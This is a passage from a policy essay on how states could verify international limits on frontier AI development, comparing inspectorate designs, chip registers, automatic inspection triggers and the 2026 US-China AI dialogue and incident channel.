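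They deliberately assume difficult conditions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. They still conclude that states, though unable to verify rules on data-centre computing today, could do so after about five years of serious effort.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes a reporting system that would need less new equipment. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company providing the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Most of the checking would fall to cloud companies, which already know their customers. The system would be weakest when a company trains models on its own chips, because it would be checking itself.

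Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with three layers. First, a permanent network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus readings that companies provide voluntarily. Second, inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly, at a state's request, or routinely at the most important facilities. Third, a suspicious enough anomaly would automatically start a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

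A fourth design, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, is a test case for an agreement between the United States and China. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request managed access if it found a discrepancy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence discussed earlier, would give a joint body less of the work because the two countries would also run separate verification.

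*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec rates a public database as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's own database gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts responsible for particular countries confirm or discard each item. Krawec gives voluntary reports by AI companies a medium rating and confidential hardware inventories a low one, because the inventories require a central body with the power to demand them.

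| Design | Who scans | Who follows up | What sets priorities | Who can start an inspection | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | states, with monitoring hardware | states, using a mutually verified data centre | each agreement | depends on the agreement | the Prover keeps its secrets; the Verifier gets results |
| UN brief | cloud companies | not specified | size of the training run | not specified | the provider and a government or international body |
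| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | a global network | a new inspectorate | anomalies and importance of the site | a state or an automatic trigger | shared among parties, details open |
| War on the Rocks | companies keep records; a joint secretariat compares them | the secretariat | terms agreed in advance | the secretariat, by requesting access | the secretariat, within narrow limits |
| Krawec's public database | independent researchers | nobody | its curators | nobody | everyone |

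The five designs cover scanning in the most detail. Only two clearly give someone the power to start an inspection, which has been the hardest power to use in other regimes.

An AI agreement could accidentally let states decide which of their own models are inspected. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* suggests that states would have to allow testing of only the models most likely to pose security risks. This would save a great deal of effort, but if each state chose its own riskiest models, a violator would leave out the one that broke the agreement. It would be safer for each state to declare all its large models and for inspectors to choose which to test.

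Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They start with what needs to be checked instead of which institution would check it, and they want governments to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of checking.

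The choice among these methods also affects who gets power. Both governments have to accept an overseer, whereas either can check a mathematical proof with its own software. Someone has to build and guard infrastructure. Shih and her co-authors caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### What each side would want

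The United States has the most to lose from an agreement that slows the leader. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. A government without a figure in mind can always postpone limits until its lead is bigger. War on the Rocks points out that a leader that expects a lasting monopoly also has little incentive to join a system of mutual warnings, even one that sets no limits, while the state behind may welcome it.

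China has reason to worry about who makes the monitoring equipment. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links Chinese distrust of Western verification technology to a dispute in 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

A chip register would sharpen this conflict because it would help inspectors find hidden data centres but also help American officials find chips that had reached China despite export controls. The United States kept those controls out of its AI talks with China in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that the United States tightened the controls on 16 November, including for overseas data centres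 where Chinese companies rent computing power. While the controls last, China has a strong reason to refuse the register.

Cryptographic proofs may be easier for China to accept. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) or data. Such proofs would not locate an undeclared data centre, so they could not replace the register.

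Other countries host chips too, and the UN brief warns that developers could rent data centres abroad to escape checks that depend on a chip's location. To prevent this, the host countries would have to accept inspectors, and they might lose customers who had come to avoid inspection. They would have little reason to agree if the United States and China had written the rules alone.

Countries without large data centres have almost the opposite interest. They would host no inspections, so false alarms would do them little harm and they could favour very sensitive triggers. In a council with one vote per state, they would easily outnumber the hosts. The choice of forum already divides the two leading powers. President Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in AI regulation, while President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China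 leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

AI companies hold most of the records that an inspectorate would need. Krawec expects that some developers might voluntarily report more to avoid stricter laws, and they could then decide what to include. An inspectorate would also compete with these companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who hoped to move to an AI company would have a reason not to raise an alarm about it. Higher pay and a waiting period before inspectors could take such a job would reduce this risk, but higher pay would raise the inspectorate's costs and a waiting period would make recruitment harder.

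### When better monitoring reveals more

Each of these parties wants assurance about the others while keeping its own secrets. According to the War on the Rocks article, AI could worsen this conflict as monitoring improves.

According to an older explanation, arms control is rare because access that shows a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. This is less of a problem for missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, than for biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

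AI clusters are large and visible, but the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military. To check the size of one training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the site uses them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

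Better analysis also increases the inspected state's exposure. Software that can find a forbidden training run in records may also reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could store the records and study them years later with more capable AI. The inspected state would therefore want to release less, but that would leave more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home could use to demand still more monitoring.

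As a remedy, the article proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what it collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether any system can do this against a hostile state.

One reply is to release only a verdict, as Cankaya's sealed room would. But even short answers can reveal a lot if they change over time. If a device reported every day whether a cluster was training a model, a rival could work out the dates of every training run. Monthly reports would hide most of the schedule, but a 30-day run could be over before the next report arrived.

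If the device reported only whether all work matched the sealed declarations, a compliant state would send the same answer every day. The answers would reveal nothing about its schedule unless there was a violation or a fault. This would remove much of the routine exposure, but it wouldn't protect the chip inventories or the details that emerge when inspectors investigate a fault.

Another reply is to begin with less sensitive work. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, lets two parties run agreed code on each other's private data and see only the result. Lawfare considers it probably good enough to start with and describes a pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agrees that it can work on a limited scale for low-sensitivity computations, but says highly sensitive ones would require serious investment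 in security. The UN brief warns that it is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. It is therefore better suited to a company and a friendly regulator than to two rival powers.

States could also settle for less certainty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. If a detection probability just above 50% is enough to deter a state, for instance, raising it to 95% would expose more secrets without changing that state's decision. Governments can't be sure of a rival's gains and losses, so they will want some margin above the minimum, even though it means exposing more secrets.

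These replies weaken the argument most where inspectors need to reach only a narrow conclusion. The argument remains strong for finding hidden data centres, which depends on combining many kinds of information. Data on power use, for instance, is useful to inspectors and spies for the same reason.

### Alarms without an accuser

States have hardly ever demanded challenge inspections, so the automatic triggers in the Uppsala proposal address a real problem. Much depends on how the triggers are calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to later work.

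Suppose a network takes one reading a week from each of 500 data centres, or 26,000 readings a year. When no forbidden training is under way, the readings follow a bell curve around a normal level. Forbidden training raises a reading by four standard deviations. The table shows what happens at different alarm thresholds, assuming the readings vary independently.

| Threshold above normal, in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Chance of catching one week of forbidden training | Chance of catching four weeks |
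|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 590 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 35 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 16% | 50% |

A threshold of 4 would catch 94% of undisguised runs that last a month and produce less than one false alarm a year. But a violator would try to disguise the run, and if it halved the rise in the readings, the chance of detection would fall to 9%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise that chance to 50% but produce 35 false alarms a year.

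A violator could also create false alarms on purpose. Suppose the inspectors can investigate 20 alarms a year and choose among them at random. If 35 alarms are false and one is real, they have a 56% chance of investigating the real one. If the violator set off another 36 harmless alarms at its own data centres, that chance would drop to 28%.

Requiring an explanation before each visit would save effort. If four-fifths of the 35 false alarms had a convincing innocent explanation, only seven would need an inspection. But the explanations would come from the inspected party, so inspectors should still visit a few of the sites whose explanations they believe.

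The inspected parties would also supply much of the data. Governments control export records and often power-grid data, and companies could stop sending voluntary readings. A sensible rule would treat missing data as an anomaly. National technical means offer a partial check, which Andersson Sundén and her co-authors want the treaty not to obstruct. All ten clauses in their data that protect these means from interference come from bilateral treaties, so a multilateral version would be new.

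States would also have to accept the results. With an automatic trigger, much of the political argument would be about where to set the threshold rather than whom to accuse, and the parties can settle that before they know who will exceed it. They can still predict who will face the most false alarms. At a threshold of 3, a country with 300 of the 500 data centres would expect 21 false alarms a year, and one with 100 would expect seven. The larger country could call this unfair even though every site followed the same rule, but giving it a higher threshold would make cheating there easier.

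An automatic trigger would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Suppose monitoring detected 84% of violations, but governments demanded an inspection in only a quarter of those cases. Inspectors would then be sent to 21% of violations. With an automatic trigger they would be sent to 84%, though the host could still refuse them entry, as North Korea did in 1993.

The parties could agree in advance on the consequences of a refusal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other. But the more severe the automatic consequences, the more harm a false alarm can do. If one alarm released the other side from its limits, a state that wanted to leave the agreement could wait for its rival's equipment to malfunction.

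Automation therefore makes most sense up to the point of inspection, because an unnecessary visit wastes some effort and may expose some secrets, while a mistaken penalty could end the agreement. Governments would still have to decide whether the inspectors' findings amounted to a violation. A great power's allies could still protect it at that point, but they would have to do so after seeing the evidence.

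### What exists now

The United States and China have agreed to talk, but neither has agreed to let the other check anything. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty.

Less than a week later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but neither mentions inspections.

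In November, Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The understanding would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

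By December the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, adds that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI research institute, urged the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

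The channel provides no verification, because each government decides what to tell the other and could hide an incident by staying silent. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if both sides used it in a crisis, but their record with an earlier hotline suggests they might not. China suspended that hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides made little use of it after agreeing to restore it in 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

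IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller structure that includes technical officials and industry representatives and has the two sides review incidents afterwards. These reviews could be a first form of follow-up if each side could question the other's account. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts, who could prepare methods before governments are ready to negotiate limits.

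AI companies have offered outsiders more access than governments require. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in training and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the plan and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. American law doesn't require companies to give evaluators this access. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories.

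The pledges alone verify nothing either. Evaluators with full access could verify much about the company that admitted them, including things no power sensor could detect. But they could not see hidden work at other companies, and a company that admitted them voluntarily could restrict their access when it mattered most. Beijing would also have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen in the United States, especially since Amodei combines his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead.

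Checks between companies have been difficult to arrange even within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Among these arrangements, the confidential-computing pilot with the UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to verification. It let an outside body get credible information about an AI system, but the company had chosen to cooperate and no treaty limit was involved.
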